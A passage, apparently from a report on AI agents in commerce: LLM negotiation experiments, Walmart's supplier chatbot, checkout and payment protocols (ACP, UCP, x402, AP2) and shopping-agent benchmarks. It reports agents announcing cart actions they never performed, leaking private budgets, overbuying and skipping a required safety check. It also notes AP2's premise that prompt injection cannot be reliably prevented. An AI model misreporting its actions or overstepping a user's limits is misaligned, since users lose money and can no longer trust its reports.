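Liang and Xu gave each agent all these figures and both sides' discount factors, and instructed it to reject any offer that would lose money. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for rational players.

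| Tier | Models | Surplus captured | Rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

With the assigned discount factors, the extra rounds eliminated another 21–34% of the surplus, depending on how impatient the two sides were. This result is more a stress test than a forecast, because software agents exchange offers in seconds. A real firm would lose almost nothing over three rounds unless a person had to approve each one.

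The loss-making contracts are more worrying, and most came from a mistake about uncertain demand. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to sell at $60 each, and demand averages 40. Sales can't exceed 40 but can fall below it, so expected sales are only about 36 if demand follows a bell curve with the spread used in the study. Expected revenue is then about $2,160. An agent that multiplies $60 by 40 gets $2,400, so it would expect a $100 profit from paying $2,300, when the expected result is a loss of about $140. Of the 138 errors that Liang and Xu classified, 109 were buyers agreeing to pay more than their expected revenue.

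Two older models that do not reason before answering caused nearly all of the loss-making contracts. 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in one, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that does reason. Flagship models had none in 720 negotiations, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. When flagship models from different companies faced one another, three of 1,440 negotiations produced a loss-making contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

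### Who gets the surplus

When two models from the same company negotiated, the stronger one got more of the surplus. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when buying from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when they swapped roles. As a seller, GPT-5.2 also held out longer than GPT-5-mini (2.46 rounds compared with 2.03) and earned more on average ($931 compared with $680).

When models from different companies negotiated, the results depended on which models were paired. The next table combines Liang and Xu's figures for the three flagship models to show the buyer's share of the surplus.

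| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was a very weak seller, and every buyer did best against it. Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest buyer across companies, with an average of 66.7%. This comparison leaves out matches between copies of the same model, so easy negotiations with Qwen3-Max raise Gemini's average but not Qwen3-Max's own. Against each seller separately, Qwen3-Max got more than Gemini did, although its lead against GPT-5.2 was only about five points. A firm that chose Qwen3-Max because it buys well would get poor results using it to sell.

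The differences between companies remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language does not fully explain them. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of each company's training explains the differences.

Of the conditions deliberately varied, patience had by far the largest effect on how the agents split the surplus. It accounted for 90% of the variation that the analysis could explain, but the analysis explained only about 15% of the total. Agents also reacted to patience less than theory predicts. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% under rational play. When the roles were reversed, the buyer got 71%, compared with about 91% under rational play. The agents' tendency towards an even split therefore gives the impatient side more than rational play would, and the patient side less.

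A firm can misstate its patience when it instructs its agent, for example by telling the agent to bargain as if delay costs the firm little when it actually costs a lot, or the reverse. When buying from a very patient seller, five of the nine models earned more on average if the instructions understated the firm's patience, perhaps because this discouraged them from rejecting decent offers. When selling for a firm that lost little from delay, all nine did best with accurate instructions. A firm would probably gain less from misstating its patience than the buyers did here, because their gains come from picking the best of three settings after seeing the results.

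### Which early failures persist

In 2025, researchers had nine models bargain over consumer products and documented several kinds of costly mistake. Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% to 3% for the stronger models. Some sellers' agents asked about the budget early on, and many buyers' agents revealed it despite instructions to keep it private unless strictly necessary. The sellers' agents then aimed for that figure, and some buyers' agents agreed to pay more than the list price. Buyers' agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price within budget. Other buyers' agents kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the session ran out of rounds.

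Simple overspending has become rare. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that frontier models closed 86–98% of the deals that could benefit both sides and broke the rule against losing money less than 1% of the time. When no such deal exists, as when an item costs the seller $40 but is worth only $35 to the buyer, the agents should end without a deal, but aggressive agents pushed some opponents into accepting a loss.

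An agent that stays within one kind of limit may not stay within another. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overspending rate of the nine models in the consumer experiment, at 0.4%, but the highest rate of loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study. The consumer experiment only required the agent to compare a price with a stated budget, while the supply-chain study required it to calculate the limit itself. Software outside the model can enforce a fixed budget, but to check a supply contract it must also calculate the expected profit correctly.

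AI agents now rarely deadlock when agreement is possible. In Liang and Xu's tests, every negotiation between flagship models ended in a deal. But a profitable contract was always possible, so the tests could not show whether an agent would walk away when no such contract exists.

Agents still reveal private information. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested negotiations among several agents and found that explicitly telling them to keep information private helped only a little. Compared with instructions that only implied privacy, explicit instructions reduced the share of private items leaked by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partial leaks, such as hints, were more common than full disclosure.

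An agent's offers can reveal its budget even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating a health insurance premium with a secret limit of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase, $100, is 40% of the first, $250. If each further increase were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017. An insurer could use this calculation to estimate the limit and decide roughly where to hold firm. The paper proposes adding calibrated randomness to the offers, which cut an observer's accuracy in guessing the limit by 43–50% and still let 90.4% of negotiations succeed.

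How much a buyer loses when the seller knows its reservation price depends on how well the seller uses it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that current language-model opponents often fail to exploit a reservation price even when they know it. This gives buyers little protection, because a seller can add a simple pricing rule that exploits it, and a more capable model may do so without one.

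### Companies that bargain with their suppliers

Large companies were automating negotiations before today's agents existed. Fortune (2021) listed Walmart among the customers of Pactum, whose chatbot negotiates contracts. The chatbot usually negotiates with a person at the supplier.

AI negotiators appeal to companies because they can handle contracts too small to justify a human negotiator. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a Harvard Business Review article co-written by a Walmart executive, reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often went unnegotiated. Hiring more buyers would have cost more than they could save. Without a chatbot, Walmart realistically would not have negotiated these contracts at all, so even a mediocre chatbot could get better terms.

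According to the trade association ASCM, Walmart tried the software in Canada with suppliers of goods and services it does not resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Of 100 suppliers invited, 64% reached an agreement, against a target of 20%. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reports that negotiations took an average of 11 days, saved 1.5%, and extended payment terms to an average of 35 days.

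Later figures are higher but hard to compare, because they cover different contracts and probably use different baselines. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, written by university researchers who studied the programme and published in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts Walmart's average savings at 7–10%. Pactum gave an average of 3% in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Both figures rest largely on what the companies disclosed. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned suppliers to a chatbot or a human buyer, which would show how much of the saving the software caused.

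Walmart's savings also don't show whether its suppliers gained or lost. Some trades can help both. Suppose Walmart can borrow at 4% a year and a small supplier at 12%. Paying a $10,000 invoice 30 days early costs Walmart about $33 in interest and saves the supplier about $99, so a $60 discount for early payment leaves both better off. A plain price cut or a later payment date mostly moves money from the supplier to Walmart. In follow-up surveys, 83% of suppliers liked being able to make counteroffers. But a teaching case from the business school Thunderbird describes how Walmart and the Danish shipping company Maersk had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

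These systems have had much less freedom than the agents in the experiments. In the systems MIT Sloan Management Review described in 2023, staff chose the acceptable trade-offs in advance and the software produced predictable outcomes within them. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises a similar arrangement today, in which anything outside the limits goes to the customer's staff. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, found that a person at Maersk approves the final agreement, while Walmart lets its system settle restocking terms for some frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. Preset limits can prevent most loss-making contracts, but they have less influence on how well the software bargains within those limits, where the quality of the other side's agent matters.

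### Whether better models solve the problem

Better models help with errors an agent makes on its own, such as accepting a price above its budget or miscalculating revenue. They help less with dividing the surplus, because a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other. In Project Deal's estimates, switching the seller from Haiku to Opus raised the price by $2.68, and switching the buyer lowered it by $2.45. If both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. Each side has a reason to pay for the better agent, largely to avoid being the one without it.

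The same separation appears in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where frontier models almost never accepted a loss when a good deal was available, but the share of the surplus they obtained varied by up to 50 percentage points. People who bargain for themselves now face capable AI opponents too. In *PieArena* (2026), students who had taken a semester-long negotiation course and been coached for the task got 53.8% of the surplus against GPT-5 in a mock hiring negotiation. With 40 negotiations in the main comparison, the students' lead over an even split was not statistically significant.

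Buying the most capable model doesn't guarantee the best deal, because a strong model can bargain badly in one role, as Qwen3-Max did as a seller. A retailer that negotiates thousands of times a day can test several models in each role and keep whichever earns the most. A person who haggles over a sofa once a year negotiates too rarely to run such tests, and may never find out how the other agent performed.

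Competition gives buyers some protection. If another shop sells the $65 coffee grinder for $52, no seller's agent can get more than $52 from a buyer who knows about it, provided the sellers' agents don't coordinate their prices. But the buyer's agent has to look for that second offer, and shopping agents often don't look very far and readily accept the first proposal they receive. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a similar weakness in frontier models acting as sellers, which concentrated on the current bid instead of investigating other potential buyers.

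*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. It also argues that agents could reduce other inequalities, particularly online platforms' power over their users. A baseline service would help people who would otherwise have a weak agent or none. Credentials look harder to get right. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max might both qualify as top models, but Qwen3-Max gave up two thirds of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2.

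## From a full cart to a paid order

An agent that has chosen a product can order it in two ways. It can use the shop's website through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, or it can send structured requests to endpoints, which are web addresses that a merchant sets up for other programs to call. Using a browser works in principle at any shop with a website, while endpoints work only where the merchant has built them. The two methods also fail in different ways.

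| | Browser | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| What the merchant must provide | A website that admits automated visitors | Product data, checkout endpoints and order updates |
| Changed pages | The agent may get stuck or click the wrong thing | No effect unless the request format changes too |
| Bot blocks | Can stop the agent at any page | Rare, because each caller identifies itself with a key |
| Stale price or stock | The agent must notice the change at checkout | The merchant's reply gives the current total or an error |
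| No reply after ordering | Clicking again may order twice | Repeating the request with the same key returns the first order |

### Through the shop's own pages

When an agent checks out through a browser, the host application sends the model a screenshot or text version of each page, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a button or typing a postcode. Getting from cart to order may take dozens of these steps. Because the model reads each page afresh, a moved button is less likely to cause an error than it was with the hand-coded BargainFinder. But a new pop-up or a pre-ticked box for an extended warranty can still lead to a failed or wrong order.

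Tax and delivery charges often appear only on the last checkout page, so an agent with a $300 limit has to check the total there. If the page freezes after the agent clicks "Place order", a careful agent would look for the order in the account's order history or the user's email before clicking again.

Many sites run software that blocks automated visitors. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, tried to open the home pages of 555 merchants on September 30, 2026. They used an automated browser and a simple program that fetches pages, both of which disclosed that they were automated and who ran them. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Another 25 sites served the page to the simple program but refused the browser, which an agent would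 need to shop.

These figures do not show that the sites refused AI agents in particular. The researchers sent no unannounced visitor for comparison, and neither of their visitors carried a cryptographic signature that a site could verify. But in fuller tests of four merchants, three blocked both announced visitors from their offer pages, while an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser could read those pages. Developers therefore have a reason not to announce their agents, the practice at issue in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity.

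A site's published rules are a poor predictor of whether it will let an agent in. Sites use a file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors may open. Of the 428 sites where de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could read this file, 44 completely barred at least one AI crawler or agent. Another 63 sites refused the request for the file, so automated visitors could not check the rules before proceeding.

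### A checkout under the Agentic Commerce Protocol

According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the payments company built the standard (ACP) with OpenAI and Meta. The merchant sets up five endpoints to create, retrieve, update, complete and cancel a checkout. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* defines the messages for purchases inside ChatGPT. Suppose the user has picked a $259 espresso machine, still wants it by Friday and still has a $300 limit. The prices below are illustrative.

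1. ChatGPT sends the merchant the machine's product number and a quantity of one. The merchant replies with a session number, the price and the status "not ready for payment", because it has no delivery address yet.
2. ChatGPT sends the address. The merchant adds $20.72 in tax and offers free delivery on Monday or $18 delivery on Thursday. The total is $279.72, and the status changes to "ready for payment".
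3. ChatGPT selects Thursday. The merchant recalculates and returns the whole cart with a new total of $297.72.
4. The user presses "Buy". OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider, together with limits on their use, and the provider returns a payment token.
5. ChatGPT sends the token to the merchant and asks it to complete the checkout. The merchant charges the token through its payment provider, creates the order and returns an order number.
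6. The merchant notifies ChatGPT when the order's status changes, for example when it ships the machine or refunds the payment.

An agent that paid after the second message would have stayed within budget but missed the Friday deadline. This mistake is easy to make because the merchant in OpenAI's sample reply selects the cheapest delivery option by default. The merchant calculates every total, but ChatGPT still has to compare the result with what the user asked for.

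The token in the fourth message is much less useful to a thief than a card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits it to a single use, a maximum amount, one currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. Here it could be used for at most $297.72 at this shop. The request for the token also includes fraud scores, such as the risk that somebody is testing stolen cards, which a merchant would otherwise struggle to judge from automated traffic. The limits don't cover the product, however, so if the session contained the wrong machine at the same price, the token would still pay for it. Proving what the user agreed to requires a signed record, such as a mandate under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

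OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* explains that the shop's name appears on the customer's card statement because the shop remains the merchant of record. The shop also handles chargebacks, which are payments a bank reverses after a complaint.

Product data can still be out of date. OpenAI recommends that merchants upload their full catalogue once a day and send changes in between, so a price in ChatGPT's search results may be hours old, but the merchant's reply at checkout replaces it. If the machine has sold out or the bank declines the card, the merchant returns an error with a standard code. Some merchants may hold stock while a session is open, since the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* says that cancelling a session releases any reserved items.

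To prevent double orders, each request carries an idempotency key, a label that identifies one attempt. If the reply to the fifth message gets lost, ChatGPT can send the same request with the same key, and the merchant returns the original order. If the key is the same but the contents differ, the merchant reports a conflict. This protection works only if the application reuses the key. An agent that gave up and started a new session would get a new key and token, and could buy a second machine.

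### What the Universal Commerce Protocol adds

Google and Shopify announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. Axios' *Google, Shopify and retailers push AI shopping standard* (2026) lists Etsy, Wayfair, Walmart and Target among the companies that helped develop it. Like ACP, UCP has checkout sessions and keeps the seller as the merchant of record. It also covers catalogue searches, shopping carts, links to a customer's existing account and support after the sale.

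A shop that uses UCP publishes a profile at a standard address on its website, so an agent can find out what an unfamiliar shop supports. The agent supplies its own profile, and they use the functions that both support. Shopify offers the checkout functions as MCP tools, which an agent can call the same way it calls a product search.

UCP also makes handing over to a person a normal part of checkout. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (2026) includes a "requires escalation" status, which comes with a link. If a furniture shop needs the buyer to choose a delivery slot, for example, the agent can pass on the link so the buyer can finish on the shop's own page. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* describes this page as already filled in, so the agent's work on the cart is not lost.

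The two protocols have become more alike, as ACP now also has carts, catalogue data and a way to act within a customer's account. UCP was still uncommon in the September 2026 survey of merchants' sites, where 28 of the 429 sites that could be checked (6.5%) had published a profile. Of those profiles, 21 pointed to shops on a single hosted platform, so much of the adoption may come from that platform's default settings rather than merchants' own decisions.

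### Paying per request with x402

Card fees usually include a fixed charge of several cents or more, so cards suit a $297.72 order better than a one-cent payment for a weather report. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 for small payments between programs. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

The name comes from 402, the web's long-unused code for "payment required". When an agent requests a paid page or service, the server replies with this code, a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet software signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and delivers the result. Neither side needs an account with the other.

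The transfer is final, and no bank can reverse it if the weather report is wrong, so the main protection is a spending limit in the wallet. x402 also has no messages for carts, delivery addresses or returns, so it suits data and computing services better than physical goods such as espresso machines.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout brought ACP to US shoppers in September 2025, starting with Etsy and Shopify. Walmart added about 200,000 products that November, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026).

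OpenAI handed the checkout back to merchants in March 2026. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the company's reason, which was that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Reports from merchants suggest that it also sold little. Shopify's president told investors on March 3 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Walmart executive Daniel Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) repeats this figure.

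Walmart's comparison was not a randomised experiment, so people who clicked through may already have been keener to buy. Walmart's replacement gives a better idea of what was missing. The company put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where customers can link their Walmart accounts, use loyalty benefits and keep the same cart as on the website.

Shoppers may not have wanted the feature much either. In a March 2026 survey reported in Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, regular users of AI answer services in the US, UK and Canada used them least for completing purchases. But few shops offered such purchases at the time, so the low use could reflect a lack of opportunity rather than a lack of interest.

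### Where agents and retailers stand in late 2026

Most large retailers now want AI services to send them customers but prefer to take the payment themselves. Shopify's catalogue makes products from millions of merchants visible in ChatGPT, and buyers pay in the merchant's own store, which opens inside the app. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* finds that most merchants with ChatGPT apps appear to do the same, although the apps can take payments. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* described retailers bringing transactions and customer data back to their own platforms.

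Google has kept more of the checkout. Gap agreed in March to sell directly inside Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google has also announced a cart that works across several retailers and lets shoppers pay with Google Pay or move their items to the merchant's site. Shopify lets agents complete some purchases, but how many requests an agent can make depends on how it identifies itself.

Payment companies are preparing for agents that buy without help. Sunil (2026) reports in *Visa partners with ChatGPT, enabling the chatbot to independently shop for you* that Visa embedded its payment network in ChatGPT in June. Yet OpenAI's new business tools in November still focused on helping people discover companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

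Even so, demand for AI-assisted shopping is growing quickly. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a 15-fold rise in AI shopping orders on Shopify, probably from a small base. It also reports tests by the company QAwerk that found checkout, product data and refunds unready for agents. In September, Meta's Muse passed ChatGPT to top Apple's app ranking ten days after its launch. In *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), PYMNTS expects that persuading shoppers to hand over their passwords, inboxes and payment details will be harder.

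### How well agents complete an order

*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simulated market where agents can only propose actions. Separate software checks each proposal and, if it is valid, updates the stock, orders and payments. The model plays either a buyer's or a merchant's agent, and everyone else follows fixed rules. One track has 200 tasks covering ten areas, including negotiation, inventory and managing existing orders. The other has 60 tasks that use a catalogue of 785,022 listings.

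Each task has several checks, and each check has a weight:

*score = sum of (weight × result of the check) ÷ sum of the weights*

In one task, the buyer wanted the best-quality product that cost at most $140 and had a warranty of at least 12 months. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one for $91 with a quality score of 82, although another at $108 scored 96. The order and payment went through correctly, and the agent received 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1.

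| Model | 200 tasks: all | 200 tasks: buyer only | Large catalogue: all | Large catalogue: buyer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% | 86.1% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85.0% | 83.9% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.7% | 84.9% | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.0% | 80.9% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.2% | 78.3% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.4% | 73.8% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
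| Qwen3.5 Plus | 73.0% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 57.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.9% | 59.0% | 79.7% | 80.0% |

These averages include partial credit, so they are higher than the share of tasks completed entirely correctly. On the 200-task track, 57% of runs passed every check, and even GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only 137 tasks. Newer models would probably do better, since all ten models tested date from the summer of 2026 or earlier.

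On the large catalogue, the models were best at sending valid requests. They averaged 94% on checks of whether the market accepted their actions, 76% on search and 74% on the final decision. On the other track, missing or incorrect evidence was the most common main cause of lost credit, at 314 of the 861 imperfect runs. Missing or incorrect actions were the main cause in 208.

A completed order can also hide a mistake. In 99 of the imperfect runs, the market's final records matched those of a fully correct run. In another run, a buyer's agent chose a cheaper, well-reviewed item over the one that met a required safety check. The payment went through because the agent had permission to buy the item, but the run scored zero.

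Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, looked more closely at the cart. They tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download, with 160 trials each. In the main set of 100 shopping trials, a simulated customer has a hidden list of products and quantities, drawn from a catalogue of 10,000 products, and asks for them over several messages. The software records when the customer first mentions each item, so it does not penalise an agent for failing to find something nobody had asked for yet. It then compares the final cart with the list:

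*precision = correct units ÷ all units in the cart*

*recall = correct units ÷ all units on the list*

A trial counts as an exact success only if the cart has every item in the right quantity and nothing else. Success rates ranged from 30% to 57%. The table shows four of the eight models. Its last column gives the average share of cart actions that the agent announced without having made a matching tool call.

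| Model | Exact cart | Everything wanted is in the cart | Precision | Recall | Announced but not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 57% | 64% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 59% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 49% | 66% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30% | 33% | 0.93 | 0.62 | 15.8% |

Qwen3.5 35B was the best at finding what customers wanted, but in 17% of trials it found everything and then bought too much. One of its carts held 28 products for a list of 15, including nine units of a sneaker when the customer wanted one. Qwen3 30B instead ran out of turns in 63% of trials. It once told a customer that it had added a cap and a beanie when it had added neither. An application can catch this kind of error by showing the user the shop's record of the cart instead of the model's description of it.

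The scores partly reflect the rules of the test. Gemma4 26B did better on complex shopping lists (53%) than on simpler requests that involved a few questions (27%), mainly because the test allowed fewer turns for the simpler ones. After a failed search, the simulated customer sometimes made the task easier by giving the exact product name, which a real shopper may not know. The trials stopped at the cart, so they did not test payment.

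### When the shop is the obstacle

In both simulations, the shop's software gives an agent everything it needs to finish the task. Real shops often don't, and a test on live websites may then count the shop's omission as the agent's failure. The benchmark by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues avoids this by keeping the task fixed and varying the merchant. It checks whether an agent can reach the offer, whether the published terms are enough to tell if the offer meets the buyer's requirements, and what evidence of those terms would remain afterwards.

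The researchers gave an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service one purchase request each, with seven requirements, such as a maximum total and a cancellation condition. They rated each requirement as determinate if the page settled it, indeterminate if they read the page and it did not, and unknown if they could not read the page. A clear "no refunds" counts as determinate, even for a buyer who needs a refund.

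None of the four merchants published enough to confirm that its offer met the request. The resort listed a nightly rate with a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent could not tell whether the stay was within budget. But its cancellation rule clearly failed the buyer's condition, so the right decision was to reject the offer. A benchmark that counted only completed bookings would have scored that decision as a failure. The airline said on one page that customers could cancel without penalty within 24 hours, and on another that part of the fare was not refundable.

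The benchmark also scores each merchant on 20 measures. Let C be the weighted share of tests that the researchers could decide and L the weighted share that the merchant passed. Then:

*observed score = 100 × L ÷ C*

*lowest possible score = 100 × L, and highest possible score = 100 × (L + 1 − C)*

The hotel and the subscription service both had an observed score of 50 with an announced visitor. At the hotel, a bot block left only 15% of the evidence readable, so its true score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. The researchers could decide 90% of the subscription service's tests, so its true score could only be between 45 and 55.

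In a larger automated assessment of 330 merchants with online stores, the simple program could work out the full price from the published pages at only 18. It failed at 178 others because tax information was missing at 137 and delivery charges were missing at 41. The remaining 134 were undecided, often because the program could not read the page. The automated rules seem to have been somewhat too strict, since an AI model that checked a sample of 192 results on prices and other terms agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures.

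The researchers also stopped before the cart, where many shops would have shown the total. An agent that can open a cart, or create an ACP session with a delivery address, can get the full price before it commits any money. An incomplete price is therefore the easiest of the benchmark's pricing problems for an agent to solve itself. Conflicting refund terms are harder, because the agent has to ask the merchant or leave the decision to the user.

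## Recording what the user has authorised

When somebody buys an espresso machine online, the shop and the bank normally assume that the cardholder saw the total and pressed "Buy". They can't assume this if an agent pays on Wednesday for a machine its user requested on Monday. A valid card and a successful payment don't show whether the user agreed to buy this machine at this price. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives this problem as the main reason for the protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2 gives shops and payment companies signed evidence of what the user approved.

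### Identity, authority and intent

A shop that receives an order from an agent has to consider the agent's identity, its authority and the user's intent. Identity covers which agent sent the order and which company runs it. Authority is what the user allows the agent to do, such as spend up to $300 at two named shops. Intent is what the user wants, such as a quiet machine in time for a birthday breakfast on Saturday.

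An agent's identity, its authority to buy and the user's intent need separate checks. An agent from a well-known company may have no permission to buy anything, and an agent that stays within its $300 limit may buy a machine that arrives after the birthday it was meant for. Software can verify identity by checking a signature, and authority by comparing the order with written limits. It can check intent only if someone has recorded the user's wishes in a form that it can compare with the cart.

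AP2 deals mainly with what the user has authorised an agent to do. It leaves identifying agents to commerce protocols such as UCP, and is meant to limit the harm an agent can do even if nobody has reason to trust it.

### The five roles in AP2

The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate. PayPal describes a Cart Mandate for purchases the user approves on the spot, an Intent Mandate for conditions the user approves in advance, and a Payment Mandate. Version 0.2 has only a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and it sets out in detail how an agent can buy while the user is away. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates this version to April 2026. Google has handed AP2's further development to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for signing in securely.

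AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Part in the purchase | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the cart and drafts the mandates | Not using one permission for several orders |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and creates the signed mandates | Getting the user's informed consent |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Supplies a payment token | Checking the Payment Mandate |
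| Merchant | Signs the checkout and fulfils the order | Checking the Checkout Mandate |
| Merchant's payment processor | Processes the payment | Checking that the token belongs to this checkout |

The shopping agent normally uses a language model, but the trusted surface must not. The trusted surface can be a wallet app, a web browser or a fixed part of the agent's own application. Merchants and payment companies may use language models to communicate, but they must check the mandates with ordinary code. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own.

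One company can fill several roles. The company behind a shopping agent might also run the approval screen and store the user's cards. This is simpler to build, but it leaves fewer independent parties to notice a mistake.

### One hash for both mandates

The agent sends the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, to the merchant. It sends the Payment Mandate, which covers the money, to the credential provider, which may share it with the card network. This split protects privacy because the card network can approve a payment without learning what the user is buying.

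The split also creates a risk that somebody will attach a Payment Mandate for one cart to a different cart. AP2 prevents this with a hash, a short string that a standard function calculates from a longer text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The merchant first writes the products, prices and terms into a checkout document and signs it. The hash is then:

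*H = SHA-256(the merchant's signed checkout)*

Both mandates contain H, as `checkout_hash` in AP2's Checkout Mandate and as `transaction_id` in the Payment Mandate. If the merchant raised the price from $259 to $269 after the user's approval, the new checkout would have a different hash and neither mandate would match it. For the same reason, a thief who copied the Payment Mandate could not use it to buy a television.

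Someone who sees H but not the cart could try to work out its contents by hashing every likely cart and looking for a match. To prevent this, AP2 requires merchants to use a type of signature that includes fresh randomness. Two identical carts then have different hashes, so guessing no longer works.

Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorises one specific checkout. An open mandate sets conditions that a later checkout must meet and identifies the agent that may use the mandate.

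### When the user is present

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how a user approves a purchase at checkout. For the espresso machine, the steps are:

1. The user asks for a machine, and the agent builds a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the checkout and asks for a mandate.
3. The agent gets a list of the user's payment methods from the credential provider and selects one. It then drafts closed versions of both mandates, each with the hash of the checkout.
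4. The trusted surface shows the user the details. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
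7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The processor and the merchant each issue a signed receipt.

In UCP, the Checkout Mandate is sent with the checkout, and the Payment Mandate replaces the payment token. As AP2 acknowledges, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this flow, because the user sees the final cart anyway. But the mandates leave a more specific record than a card payment does, so if the wrong machine arrives, the user can show which one they approved.

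The record is reliable only to the extent that the user understood what they approved. The AP2 documentation includes sample data for a screen asking the user to approve the purchase of a $150 rabbit. The screen gives the names of the shop and the item, the quantity, the price and the total, but no delivery date or return terms. A user buying an espresso machine through a screen like this could easily approve one that would arrive too late.

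### When the user is away

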